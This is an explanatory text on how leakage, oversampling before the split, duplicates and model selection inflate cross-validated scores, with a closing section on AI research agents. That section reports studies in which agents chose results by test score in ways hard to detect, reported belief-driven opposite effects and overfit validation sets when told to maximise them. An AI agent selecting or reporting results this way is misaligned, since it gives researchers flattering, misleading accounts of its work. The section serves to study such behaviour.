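These results are compatible with Roth and Sharma's because the two studies make different comparisons. Moscovich and Rosset compare a leaky estimate with the same model's error on new cases, whereas Roth and Sharma compare it with a clean estimate, which comes from slightly different models. If preprocessing on more data improves a model but also biases its score downwards, the two effects can cancel out, leaving the leaky and clean scores about equal.

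The datasets also don't cover the conditions where the bias could be largest. Most of Roth's had many cases and few features. Four of Sharma's eight had a clean AUC above 0.98, and between 32% and 63% of the cases were positive, so no class was rare. Moscovich and Rosset's examples are all simulated regressions, so they don't show how much the AUC would change with ten positive cases. Moscovich and Rosset cite an earlier study of gene data by Hornung and colleagues, in which PCA on the whole dataset made the results look too good. Roth found almost no effect, but on datasets with far fewer features.

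For a dataset with 100 patients and thousands of features, there is therefore little evidence that PCA or a variance filter is safe to run first. Running either inside the folds takes only a little more computation. If analysts receive data that someone else has already processed and cannot redo the work, earlier scaling is unlikely to matter much, but they should find out whether anyone used the outcomes to choose or construct the features.

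## Why does oversampling before the split produce near-perfect scores?

Oversampling before the split puts copies or near-copies of the test positives into the training set. A flexible model can then recognise those positives without learning anything about the disease, and its AUC can exceed 0.9 even on pure noise. Duplicate cases and repeated records from one person cause the same problem, usually in a milder form.

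### How SMOTE creates new positives

Oversampling adds positives to the training data so that the learner does not ignore the rare class. The simplest method copies existing positives at random. Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues (2002), in *SMOTE*, argued that copying makes a decision tree draw small, very specific regions around the copied cases. Their alternative, the Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique, creates new positives instead:

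1. Take a positive and find its five nearest neighbours among the other positives.
2. Choose one of these neighbours at random.
3. Place a new case at a random point on the straight line between the two.
4. Label the new case positive, and repeat until there are enough.

If xᵢ and xⱼ are the features of the two real positives, the new case is

x_new = xᵢ + λ(xⱼ − xᵢ)

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose one patient has blood measurements of 5.0 and 2.0, and the chosen neighbour has 7.0 and 3.0. With λ = 0.25, the synthetic patient has 5.5 and 2.25.

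The running example has 10 positives and 90 negatives, so balancing the classes takes 80 synthetic positives, eight starting from each real one. Each synthetic positive blends two real positives, so the positive class still comes from only ten people.

Like other preprocessing that learns from the data, SMOTE should use only the training folds, and the test cases should all be real. Chawla and colleagues appear to have followed this themselves in a ten-fold experiment on mammography data, where they describe a training set with about 233 of the 260 positives and then oversample it.

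### Following one positive through the folds

If the analyst instead balances all the data first and then makes ten stratified folds, each fold has nine positives and nine negatives. SMOTE uses each real positive, such as patient A, as the starting point for eight synthetic cases and, on average, as the chosen neighbour for another eight. About 16 of the 80 synthetic positives therefore lie on a line that ends at A.

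When patient A is in the test fold, each of the 16 synthetic cases made partly from A has a 91% chance of being in the training folds, so about 15 of the 81 training positives are made partly from A. Each lies on a line between A and another sick patient. The closest to A, measured as a fraction of its line's length, is on average only a sixteenth of the way along. A nearest-neighbour classifier or a deep decision tree can label A correctly from such a case, even if A has nothing in common with other sick patients.

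Eight of the nine positives in a typical test fold are synthetic, each interpolated between two real patients, and each of those patients is in the training set about nine times out of ten. The test therefore mostly measures whether the model can recognise points between positives it has already seen.

In the correct order, A goes into the test fold before SMOTE runs. SMOTE then generates 72 synthetic positives from the nine remaining real ones, so none of the synthetic positives depends on A.

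With simple copying, the training set contains A itself. Blagus and Lusa (2015), in *Joint use of over- and under-sampling techniques and cross-validation*, derive the probability that a test positive has a copy in the training set. For k folds and r versions of each positive, including the original, it is approximately

1 − (1/k)^(r − 1)

With two versions of each positive and ten folds, the chance that a test positive has a copy in the training set is 90%. Balancing the running example requires nine versions of each positive, so the chance that a test positive has no copy in the training set is less than one in 100 million.

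### Why stratified folds hide the error

After oversampling, each fold has nine positives and nine negatives, so the fold scores are likely to be steady. But stratification uses only the class labels, so it can put a synthetic case in a different fold from the patients it came from. Repeating the cross-validation with new folds gives the same inflated score.

Balanced test folds also raise precision and F1 even without leakage, because both depend on prevalence. The model from the first section that finds 6 of the 10 positives has a precision of 40% and an F1 of 0.48. With 90 cases of each class, the same error rates give a precision of 86% and an F1 of 0.71, but the clinic's patients are not balanced.

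Comparing training and test scores, a common check for overfitting, can favour the invalid procedure, because oversampling before the split narrows the gap between them. Santos, Soares and colleagues tested 15 oversampling methods on 86 datasets in *Cross-Validation for Imbalanced Datasets*. Without oversampling, the training AUC exceeded the test AUC by 0.069 on average. The gap was 0.087 with SMOTE inside the folds, but only 0.023 with SMOTE before the split.

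Santos and colleagues distinguish overfitting from overoptimism. A model overfits when it adapts too closely to its training cases, and a valid test reveals this. Overoptimism occurs when the test cases are too similar to the training cases for the test to reveal overfitting. Copying cases can cause overfitting even when the analyst splits the data first, but overoptimism comes from oversampling before the split.

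### The preterm-birth studies

The clearest case comes from research on predicting preterm birth. Electrohysterography records the electrical activity of the uterus through electrodes on the abdomen. In 2008, researchers released a public dataset of 300 such recordings, each from a different pregnancy, of which only 38 ended in preterm birth.

Many later studies reported almost perfect predictions from these recordings. Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020), in *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, found 24 machine-learning studies of the dataset and suspected 11 of them of oversampling before the split. Another eight had tested on a subset of the recordings, often a balanced one, and two had cut recordings into segments without clearly keeping each recording's segments on the same side of the split. Vandewiele and colleagues judged only the remaining three to be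 methodologically sound.

Vandewiele and colleagues then rebuilt the 11 suspected studies, implementing more than fifty kinds of features. Where a paper left out a detail, they filled it in as favourably as possible. They ran each method with stratified ten-fold cross-validation, once oversampling before the split and once oversampling inside the folds.

| | AUC |
|---|---|
| Published, in the seven studies that reported an AUC | 0.89 to 0.99 |
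| The same seven rebuilt, oversampling before the split | 0.92 to 0.99 |
| All 11 rebuilt, oversampling inside the folds | 0.47 to 0.62 |
| All 11 rebuilt, no oversampling | 0.43 to 0.58 |

The other four studies reported accuracies of 83% to 97%, and oversampling before the split gave 86% to 99%. Balancing the data also changes what an accuracy score means. One of these studies reported 83%, which is well above the 50% expected from guessing on balanced data, but always predicting a birth at term would be right for 87% of the original recordings.

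Vandewiele and colleagues could get close to the published results only by oversampling before the split. The evidence that the original studies did the same is indirect, since a rebuilt study may differ from the original in some detail. But a small difference is unlikely to raise an AUC from 0.6 to 0.99, and the same explanation fits all eleven studies.

The corrected scores provide little evidence that these methods work. With 38 preterm births and 260 births at term (two recordings were too short to use), the AUC of a useless model has a standard error of about 0.05. The highest corrected AUC, 0.62, is about two and a half standard errors above chance, but it is the best of eleven results from the same recordings.

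To isolate the mechanism, Vandewiele and colleagues also generated 10,000 cases with five random features and labelled 10% of them positive at random. Even with this large dataset, using SMOTE before the split gave an AUC of 0.95. Using it on the training data alone gave 0.48, and leaving it out gave 0.49.

### How much does the score rise?

Vandewiele and colleagues studied one dataset in depth. *Applying oversampling before cross-validation will lead to high bias in radiomics* (Demircioğlu, 2024) compared oversampling before and after the split on 15 datasets of features from medical images. Each experiment repeated stratified five-fold cross-validation 30 times and, in each repeat, kept the combination of feature selection and classifier with the highest AUC.

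Oversampling before the split raised the AUC by up to 0.34. The increase grew by roughly 0.10 for each unit increase in the ratio of majority to minority cases, because a more imbalanced dataset needs more synthetic cases. The largest ratio in these datasets was 4, so this trend cannot be extrapolated to the running example, where the ratio is 9 and the AUC would reach its maximum of 1. Demircioğlu also tried two undersampling methods, including random undersampling, which discards negatives instead of adding positives. Applying either before the split changed the AUC by at most 0.042.

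Readers can use this contrast to judge published results. Demircioğlu discusses a study that predicted lung metastases in 9,738 patients with thyroid cancer, 212 of whom had them. The researchers resampled the data before training and reported an AUC of 0.99 with oversampling but 0.85 with undersampling, and the lower figure is probably closer to the truth.

Blagus and Lusa ran the comparison on random data, where the correct AUC is 0.5. The table shows their results for decision trees with two folds and 1,000 cases, 100 of them positive. In their version of SMOTE, the analyst also discards negatives until the number left equals the number of new positives.

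| Method | AUC, before split | AUC, inside folds | F1, before split | F1, inside folds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random undersampling | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Copying positives | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| SMOTE, one new case per positive | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| SMOTE, five new cases per positive | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.16 |

Blagus and Lusa conclude that random undersampling is safe from this error. This is true of the AUC, but undersampling before the split triples the F1 score because it makes half of the test cases positive. SMOTE with one new case per positive also has a high F1 because positives then outnumber negatives by two to one. Some other undersampling methods can inflate the AUC too. For example, if an analyst keeps only negatives from the same cluster, those cases resemble each other and are easier to classify.

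On real data, the error can also lead to the wrong choice of method. In a hepatitis dataset with 32 positives among 155 patients, oversampling looked best when Blagus and Lusa sampled before the split. When they sampled inside the folds, it was the worst of the methods they tried, and undersampling was much better. The inflation was greatest for gene data. When they predicted breast cancer relapse in 286 patients, applying SMOTE before the split gave an AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.54 when it was applied inside the folds.

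The effect is usually smaller in real datasets with more cases. Roth cut 206 datasets down to several sizes. The average rise in AUC was 0.247 with 50 cases, 0.212 with 100, 0.109 with 500 and 0.069 with 2,000.

Roth describes this experiment inconsistently, with oversampling before the split in the results section but cases added to only one side of the split in the introduction. If the copies had stayed in the training set, the test would have been valid and the AUC would have been unlikely to rise by 0.25. An increase this large therefore suggests that Roth oversampled before splitting, in which case the results fit those of the other studies.

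More data reduces the inflation because the model can learn real patterns, which leaves less room for the score to rise, but the copies remain. In Blagus and Lusa's random data, where there is nothing to learn, copying cases before the split still inflated the AUC by 0.30 with 1,000 cases, compared with 0.40 with 100. Using a classifier flexible enough to memorise individual cases, Demircioğlu found that the inflation on random data hardly depended on sample size.

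### How common is the error?

Demircioğlu found that 5 of 34 radiomics papers from 2023 that dealt with class imbalance had apparently resampled before splitting (15%, 95% Wilson interval 6% to 30%). In *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026) drew 300 applications of SMOTE at random from many fields and estimated that 37% had made this error. The two samples differ in field and period, and both estimates depend on how clearly papers describe the order of their steps.

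Specialists in imbalanced data rarely make the mistake of oversampling before they split the data. In Santos and colleagues' review, all but one of the papers that systematically compared sampling methods had split the data first. The error was more common in papers that mainly aimed to solve a particular classification problem. Santos and colleagues suggest that these researchers treated SMOTE as ordinary preprocessing, to be finished before the analysis began.

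### Does oversampling help when done correctly?

Oversampling inside the folds can improve a model, but usually by far less than the inflated scores suggest. In the preterm-birth data, it raised the AUC of all 11 methods, by 0.044 on average (range 0.016 to 0.112). These gains are not independent, because they all come from the same 38 positives. Demircioğlu cites the preterm-birth paper as finding a bias of only 3% to 10%, but those figures are the improvement from correct oversampling, and the inflation was several times larger.

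Blagus and Lusa found that undersampling, copying and SMOTE performed about equally well inside the folds. Intharah and colleagues reviewed a much larger literature and found that, in papers proposing a new variant of SMOTE, the variant beat the original in 79% of the comparisons that had a winner. But in independent studies, the gains from oversampling shrank when researchers used strong learners and tuned the threshold. Intharah and colleagues conclude that, for tabular data, nobody should publish another variant without comparing it with class weights and a tuned threshold.

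The threshold matters because much of what oversampling does is to shift the predicted risks upwards. Suppose a model learns the risks in the running example correctly, with 10% of patients positive. Training it on nine copies of each positive multiplies the odds of disease by nine:

| True risk | Predicted risk after balancing |
|---|---|
| 2% | 16% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 40% | 86% |

The patients' ranking stays the same, so the AUC does not change. At the usual threshold of 50%, the balanced model flags everyone with a true risk above 10%, while the original model flags only those above 50%. The balanced model may therefore have much higher sensitivity at that threshold, but lowering the original model's threshold to 10% would flag exactly the same patients.

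The predicted risks are now badly calibrated: they no longer match how often patients turn out to be sick. A doctor who tells a patient that the risk is 50% when it is 10% may recommend unnecessary treatment. If oversampling makes exact copies, dividing the predicted odds by nine would undo the shift in this idealised example. SMOTE also changes where the positives lie, so the same correction is only approximate.

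Oversampling before the split can hide this damage. Demircioğlu measured the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1), so lower is better. Oversampling before splitting the data lowered the score by up to 0.18. Demircioğlu treats this as a bias in calibration, but the Brier score also improves when a model separates the classes better, and leakage made the separation look better than it was. The test folds were also balanced, so inflated risk predictions matched them better than they would match real patients.

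A clinic that mainly needs accurate risk estimates has little reason to oversample. If it needs a yes-or-no decision, it can compare oversampling, class weights and a lower threshold, making each choice inside the training folds. SMOTE with five neighbours needs at least six positives in every training set. If the dataset has only ten, a training set can fall below six when the analyst splits the training folds again for tuning.

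### Duplicates

A dataset can contain copies even without oversampling. A patient may appear twice after two databases are merged, or an analyst may add rotated versions of each image to enlarge the dataset. If copies end up on both sides of the split, some test examples will be the same, or nearly the same, as examples the model was trained on.

A simple calculation shows why oversampling does more damage than ordinary duplicates. Suppose the model recognises a share d₁ of the test positives and gives them the highest scores, and recognises a share d₀ of the test negatives and gives them the lowest. If its AUC on all other cases is A, then it misranks a pair only when it recognises neither case and also gets their order wrong. Its apparent AUC is

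1 − (1 − d₁)(1 − d₀)(1 − A)

If the minority class is oversampled before the split, a model that memorises its training cases recognises almost every minority-class test case (d₁ is almost 1). Its AUC is then close to 1, whatever its AUC on cases it doesn't recognise (A). With ordinary duplicates, the model usually recognises only a small share of each class (d₁ and d₀ are small). For example, if it recognises 20% of each class and A is 0.70, the apparent AUC is 0.81.

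Real models recognise only some of the copies. Sharma added copies of 20% of the test cases to the training set, and the AUC rose by an average of 0.015 across eight datasets. On the survey of 6,366 people from the previous section, where the clean AUC was about 0.70, it rose by 0.036, about a third of what perfect recognition would give. Random forests gained 0.026 on average, and logistic regression gained only 0.007 because it has few coefficients in which to store individual cases.

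Roth found a similar pattern across six types of model. Duplicates had the least effect on naive Bayes, a simple method that treats the features as independent within each class, and the most effect on unrestricted decision trees. The gap between decision trees and logistic regression grew from 0.011 when 5% of cases had duplicates to 0.064 when 30% did. Roth also found that SMOTE, which blends two positives, and simple copying led to almost the same inflation on 777 imbalanced datasets.

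Exact duplicates are easy to remove before forming the folds. For near-duplicates and altered images, Baygin and colleagues recommend tracing every record to its source and keeping everything from that source in the same fold.

### Several records from one person

Suppose the clinic takes five recordings from each of its 100 patients. The dataset now has 500 rows, but the 50 positive rows still come from only ten people with the disease. If the analyst divides the rows at random into ten folds, the formula for copies applies again with r = 5, so a test recording has a 99.99% chance of sharing its patient with at least one training recording.

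Different recordings of the same patient may share the patient's anatomy, sensor position or device characteristics. A model can use these to recognise the patient and repeat the diagnosis it learned from the other recordings. This works in cross-validation but not for a new patient, whose diagnosis the model has never seen.

Whether this is an error depends on the independent unit, meaning whatever will be new when people use the model. A model for diagnosing new patients must be tested on new patients. A personalised model may legitimately learn from a person's earlier recordings if it will interpret that person's later ones. If other hospitals will use the model, the independent unit is the hospital, because scanners and referral patterns can reveal which hospital a record came from. In a text dataset made by inserting different names into a few templates, the independent unit may be the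 template.

The number of rows can also make a score look far too precise. If N rows come in groups of average size m, and records in the same group have a correlation of ρ, the effective sample size is roughly

N / [ 1 + (m − 1)ρ ]

Baygin and colleagues calculate an effective sample size of about 48 for 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people, with a correlation of 0.6 between segments from the same person. This is much closer to the number of people than to the number of segments. The correlation is rarely known, so they advise using the number of people as the main guide to sample size.

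### Grouped and stratified-grouped folds

Grouped cross-validation keeps all records from the same person, site or other independent unit in the same fold. With one group per fold, this becomes leave-one-subject-out or leave-one-site-out cross-validation.

Random grouped folds can leave some folds without positives, so analysts often stratify them as well. A common algorithm works greedily:

1. Count the positive and negative records in each group.
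2. Sort the groups so that those with the most uneven class counts come first.
3. Put each group in turn into the fold where it keeps the class proportions most equal.
4. Never divide a group, even if the folds stay unbalanced.

Stratification alone can put the same person's records in both the training and test sets. Grouping records by person prevents this but can leave the classes unbalanced. When grouping and stratification conflict, grouping has to take priority, because an unbalanced fold can still give a valid test of new patients. Grouping also limits the number of useful folds. If ten positive records come from only four people, at most four folds can contain a positive, and the measured sensitivity depends on those four people.

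The analyst must also decide how to weight people with different numbers of records. Suppose a model is right on all 50 records from one patient but on only 2 of the 5 records from each of nine others. Its accuracy is 72% across all records and 46% when averaged over patients. The per-record figure is relevant if future records will be distributed in the same uneven way, and the per-patient figure if each patient matters equally.

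Grouping lowers the score much more in some cases than in others. Baygin and colleagues give a teaching example with invented figures for 30 people, in which accuracy is 97% with random folds and 71% when one person is left out at a time. Roth measured the difference on a real dataset for predicting clicks on adverts, where random folds gave an AUC only about 0.01 higher than folds that kept each advert's records together.

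That small difference may not apply to medical data. The same advert gets clicks on some occasions and not on others, so recognising it only partly helps a model predict the outcome, whereas a patient's diagnosis is often the same in every record. Roth notes that most public datasets have lost the columns that identify people or customers, which makes such comparisons rare. Without those columns, an analyst may also be unable to form valid groups.

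Time can create a similar problem when a model will predict future cases. For 14 datasets with genuine timestamps, Roth compared random splits with splits that trained only on earlier cases, keeping the training sets the same size. The random splits gave an AUC 0.023 higher on average, but they scored higher in only about eight of the 14 datasets. Credit card fraud, whose patterns change over time, had one of the largest differences. For such data, the analyst should test on cases later than the training cases. If the same customers appear repeatedly and the model is meant for new ones, the analyst should also keep each customer on one side of the split.

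## How does choosing a model on the same folds inflate its score?

The cross-validated score of the best of several models is usually too high. Every score depends partly on chance, and the highest tends to belong to a model whose score was raised by chance on these particular patients. This selection bias occurs even if every model trains only on its own training folds. It grows with the number of models tried and with the noise in each score, so it can be large when there are only ten positives.

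### The best of several useless models

Suppose the clinic tries K models on the running example, and none of them has any real skill. Each model's AUC then averages 0.5, and the earlier formula for the variance of an AUC simplifies to a standard deviation of

σ = √[ (n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 n₁n₀) ]

This is 0.097 for 10 positives and 90 negatives. If the K AUCs are independent and roughly normally distributed, the highest of them averages

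0.5 + σ × e(K)

where e(K) is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for 100. The best of ten useless models therefore has an average AUC of about 0.65.

In practice the scores are not independent, because similar models tend to succeed and fail on the same patients. If every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, each score is the sum of a shared part, which moves all K scores together, and an individual part with a standard deviation of σ√(1 − ρ). The shared part averages zero and has no effect on which model wins, so the expected best AUC is

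0.5 + σ√(1 − ρ) × e(K)

| Useless models tried | Best AUC, independent scores | Best AUC, correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.81 | 0.64 |

These figures are approximate because real AUCs are not exactly normally distributed and some pairs of models are more alike than others. The value of 0.097 also assumes a fixed scoring rule that ranks all 100 patients together. For random scores, averaging the AUC over ten stratified folds instead raises this value only to 0.101.

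A rare class makes the inflation larger, as it does with feature selection. With 50 positives and 50 negatives, the best of ten independent useless models would average 0.59 instead of 0.65.

Some models usually are better than others, so the best score reflects both real improvement and luck. Let τ be the standard deviation of the models' true AUCs, and let s = σ√(1 − ρ) be the standard deviation of the noise specific to each model. If the true AUCs and this noise are normally distributed, the winner's expected score exceeds the average model's by e(K) × √(τ² + s²). A share τ²/(τ² + s²) of this is real, and the rest is inflation. For example, suppose ten models have an average AUC of 0.70, τ is 0.03 and ρ is 0.8. The winner's score averages 0.78, but its true AUC averages only 0.73. Choosing the winner therefore improves the true AUC by about 0.03 on average, but the reported score is about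 0.05 too high.

### Tuning on pure noise

Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, measured this bias on data whose features were unrelated to the classes. They generated at least 1,000 datasets, each with 40 cases in two equal classes and 6,000 random features, so every classifier had a true error of 50%. On each dataset they chose a classifier's settings by minimising its cross-validated error, then tested the tuned classifier on 20,000 new cases.

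The cross-validated error after tuning averaged 37.8% for shrunken centroids, a method that assigns each case to the nearest class average after pulling the averages closer together. It averaged 41.7% for a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that best separates the classes. The error appeared to be below 30% in 18.5% of datasets for shrunken centroids and in 22.2% for the support vector machine. The abstract gives this last figure as 38%, which does not match the paper's table. For the support vector machine, Varma and Simon repeated feature selection for each test case with that case left out, so selecting features before cross-validation cannot explain the inflation. For shrunken centroids, they tuned only one setting.

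They also explain the effect with a simple formula. Suppose K settings are equally good, and each setting's estimated error is as likely to be too low as too high. If the estimates are independent, the lowest one is below the true error with probability

1 − (1/2)^K

When ten settings perform equally well, and each one's cross-validation score is equally likely to fall above or below that true performance, the highest score will be too high 99.9% of the time if the scores are independent. If the scores are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.8 between each pair, the figure is about 77%, so choosing the best of even ten very similar settings will usually produce an inflated score.

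When Varma and Simon repeated the tuning inside each training set, as nested cross-validation does, the optimism disappeared. On pure noise, the average error estimate for shrunken centroids was 54.2%, compared with a true error of 50.0%. On data with ten informative features, the estimate for the support vector machine was 35.3%, compared with a true error of 32.0%. Varma and Simon attribute both gaps to training on 39 cases instead of 40, but that cannot explain the gap on pure noise, where the true error is 50% at any training size. The leave-one-out bias described earlier is a more likely cause, since removing a case leaves its own class in the minority.

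The pessimistic bias from smaller training sets can partly offset selection bias. An analyst cannot rely on this, because the size of each bias depends on the data and on how many models the analyst tries.

### How a noisy score picks worse models

Tuning a model on the same folds used to score it can lead to a worse model as well as an inflated score. In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) simulated 1,000 datasets of 64 cases and adjusted a flexible classifier's settings step by step to reduce its four-fold cross-validated error. On average, the cross-validated error fell throughout the search, but the true error fell only for the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose, because further adjustments fitted the peculiarities of the 64 cases in each dataset.

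A score's variance can matter more than its bias in model selection. A score that overrated every model by five points would still rank them correctly, but one that is correct on average and very noisy might not.

Cawley and Talbot then compared two versions of the classifier on 13 benchmark datasets, one with a single scale setting for all features and the other with a separate setting for each feature. The flexible version can always reproduce the simple one, so with perfect tuning it would never be worse. But on eight of the datasets, it did better on the cross-validation criterion used for tuning and worse on the test cases. On a heart disease dataset with 170 training cases, the criterion (a sum of squared leave-one-out errors) improved from 42.6 to 37.0, while the test error rose from 16.7% to 22.8%.

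The inflation from ordinary tuning can be small, however. Cawley and Talbot also tuned the simple version once on all the data, then ran ten-fold cross-validation with those settings fixed. Compared with tuning afresh in each fold, this understated the error on all 13 datasets, but the median difference was only 0.2 percentage points and the largest was 1.2. They tuned only two settings, and most of the datasets were larger than the running example.

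Yang and Zhao (2026), in *Reproducibility and Leakage-Controlled Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models for Chronic Kidney Disease Classification*, found a similarly small effect in a dataset of 400 patient records. They compared 81 combinations of preprocessing and classifier, 54 of which kept all the records. The best of these 54 had a cross-validated accuracy of 99.4%. Repeating the whole selection inside each training set gave 98.45%, although the winning combination changed from fold to fold. Many of the combinations were almost perfect on this dataset, so luck could add little to the best score.

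*Overtuning* is a recent name for tuning that goes too far. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, define it by looking back over a search at every configuration that was in the lead at some point:

overtuning = true error of the final leader − lowest true error of any leader so far

Overtuning is different from score inflation. Every leader's score could be far too optimistic without any overtuning, as long as the search ended on the leader with the lowest true error.

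Schneider and colleagues reanalysed tuning runs from seven published collections, excluding runs in which tuning never noticeably improved the model. About 60% of the remaining runs had no overtuning. In about 10%, the final model was worse than the first configuration tried.

They also examined 14,400 runs in more detail, each with 500 random configurations on a dataset of 500, 1,000 or 5,000 cases. Compared with a single hold-out split, five-fold cross-validation reduced the odds of overtuning by about 25%, and repeating it five times reduced them by 38%. Using 5,000 cases instead of 500 reduced the odds by 47%. The odds were five times as high for a flexible method based on decision trees as for a penalised linear model. The running example is smaller than any of these datasets, so overtuning is likely to be more common there.

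A procedure that selects better models can also produce a more inflated score. In runs that used a hold-out split and the AUC, drawing a new split for each configuration led to better final models but widened the gap between validation and test performance by 0.055. The formula for correlated scores suggests that the gap grew because new splits make the configurations' errors less correlated, so chance raises the highest score more.

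### Configurations, seeds and sample size

Roth measured the effect of choosing a model on the test set across the same large collection of benchmark datasets. Each experiment drew k configurations at random from a pool of 19, which covered random forests, logistic regression and decision trees. Roth took the best test AUC among the k and subtracted the cross-validated AUC of a single configuration picked at random. Part of this difference is real improvement, because the best of several configurations is often better than a random one.

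| Configurations tried | Average difference in AUC |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.021 |
| 2 | −0.002 |
| 5 | +0.022 |
| 10 | +0.040 |
| 15 | +0.043 |
| 19 | +0.044 |

The first row should be zero, because with k = 1 both sides use one random configuration. Roth attributes the −0.021 to noise, but it is about 25 standard errors from zero. The baseline seems too high for some other reason. If so, the increase from one configuration to ten, 0.061, is a better measure of the effect. Measured from the first row, the increases roughly follow the expected-maximum formula with a standard deviation of 0.037.

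Choosing a random seed offers no such improvement. A seed fixes the random choices a procedure makes during training, so a high score from a lucky seed is almost no evidence of better performance on new patients. Logistic regression gives the same model for every seed, so its inflation was zero. For random forests, reporting the best seed raised the AUC by 0.012 with 5 seeds, 0.016 with 10, 0.021 with 25, 0.024 with 50 and 0.026 with 100. The expected-maximum formula with a standard deviation of 0.0105 reproduces all five figures to three decimal places.

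In a separate experiment, choosing the best of ten seeds raised the AUC by 0.045, almost three times as much. This may be because the seeds in that experiment also changed how the data were split.

Roth then repeated both kinds of selection on samples of different sizes:

| Cases | Best configuration | Best of ten seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | +0.115 | +0.137 |
| 100 | +0.083 | +0.105 |
| 200 | +0.068 | +0.084 |
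| 500 | +0.049 | +0.060 |
| 2,000 | +0.053 | +0.059 |
| 5,000 | +0.036 | +0.007 |
| 10,000 | +0.039 | +0.005 |

Roth concludes that the inflation from choosing the best seed is pure noise and disappears in large datasets, while choosing among configurations keeps a real benefit. The evidence for this lasting benefit is good, since with 100,000 cases choosing the best configuration still raised the AUC by 0.035, whereas choosing the best seed raised it by only 0.003.

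Roth also estimates that noise accounts for about 90% of the gain from choosing a configuration in a dataset of typical size (about 1,900 cases). This estimate is less certain because it assumes that the seed experiment measures the same noise as the configuration experiment. With up to 2,000 cases, choosing a seed raised the score more than choosing a configuration did, which suggests that the seed experiment was noisier. The seed effect also fell by almost 90% between 2,000 and 5,000 cases, whereas noise proportional to 1/√n would fall by only 37%. The rows for 5,000 and 10,000 cases come from a different set of datasets, which may explain part of the drop.

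### Choices between analyses

Much selection happens outside any formal search. An analyst might drop an unusual patient, switch from ten folds to five, try another way of filling in missing values, or stop as soon as the score looks good enough. Each time the analyst keeps whichever version scores better, the final score is the best of a larger number of attempts. If the clinic's team tries five variants of a useless model and the variants' scores have a correlation of 0.8, the best AUC will average 0.55, even if the team reports only one analysis.

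The choice of metric gives the analyst another chance to find a flattering result. Roth compared logistic regression with random forests on 100 datasets using six common metrics. On 31% of the datasets, which method won depended on the metric, so an analyst who prefers one method can often find a metric that favours it.

Researchers can inflate a score this way without being dishonest. Each choice can seem reasonable given the data, even though different data would have led to a different choice. Statisticians call this the garden of forking paths. Readers of the final paper see only the choices the researchers kept. Automating the tuning does not solve the problem if a person still looks at the final score and changes the procedure.

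### Automated research agents

AI agents that write and run their own analysis code make such searches much cheaper. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) had each agent fit 100 statistical models to a dataset and choose one to report. An analysis took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68. The agents received opposing beliefs about the research question, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, but identical instructions to analyse the data rigorously.

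Agents with opposing beliefs got nearly the same results in the first round of ten models. The difference between their results grew as they tried more models, and grew again when they chose what to report. The two groups reported opposite effects even after Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration data to remove any real relationship. Yet 86% of the final analyses passed an AI review for major errors, and most of the human experts approved 78% of a sample of 40.

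These agents estimated effects, not cross-validated scores, but a preference for a high AUC could influence the choice of model in the same way. Miao and colleagues propose reporting an *m-value*, the probability that another plausible analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme. They estimate it by having agents run many analyses and record them all. Of the analyses that human research teams reported on the immigration question, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05. This might indicate selective reporting, but human teams may also use reasonable methods that the agents rarely try.

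Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested whether two automated research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, select results by test score. They gave each system five candidate experiments whose training, validation and test scores all had the same ranking. They then reversed the order of the test scores and left the others unchanged, which would make no difference to a system that ignored the test set. Agent Laboratory chose the candidate with the best validation score in 78.5% of trials before the reversal and 43.5% after it. For The AI Scientist v2, the share fell from 82% to 31.5%, and in 49% of trials after the reversal it chose the candidate with the worst validation score and the best test score.

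The reversed scores were artificial, so the experiment shows how these systems choose but doesn't measure how much their published scores are inflated. The selection was also hard to detect. A language model given only the finished paper identified it with 53.5% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. When also given the code and logs, it reached 70%.

Other agent designs also reuse their evaluation data. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes an agent that searches using single noisy scores, although an honest claim must be about the average score. The agent in *MAGNET* (2026) uses one evaluation set to analyse errors, choose models and decide when to stop. The paper warns that this can cause overfitting, and recommends a separate test set or, if the dataset is too small for one, an explicit statement of the risk.

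*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment with agents in data science competitions. Choosing each agent's final solution by its test score instead of its validation score raised the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. Better selection could gain at most that much, because the best of many test scores is also partly luck. The paper attributes the overfitting reported in earlier agents to noisy evaluation rather than memorised data. Its own system uses one hidden 10% of the data to guide the search and another 10% to choose the final solution. In the running example, each of these parts would contain ten patients and only one positive.

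With large validation sets, agents may overfit very little. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) let agents search for good models on eight tasks, most with validation sets of 5,000 to 50,000 cases. (This is Aaron Roth, not the author of the leakage study.) The researchers then gave a new agent the training data and a description of the winning strategy in at most 32 tokens, or about two dozen words. Without any validation data, the new agent largely matched the original performance. A description that short can hold little about the peculiarities of a validation set, so most of the progress was probably real. But when agents could access the validation data and were told to maximise the validation score at all costs, 38 of 102 saved models did over 10% better on the validation data than on untouched data.

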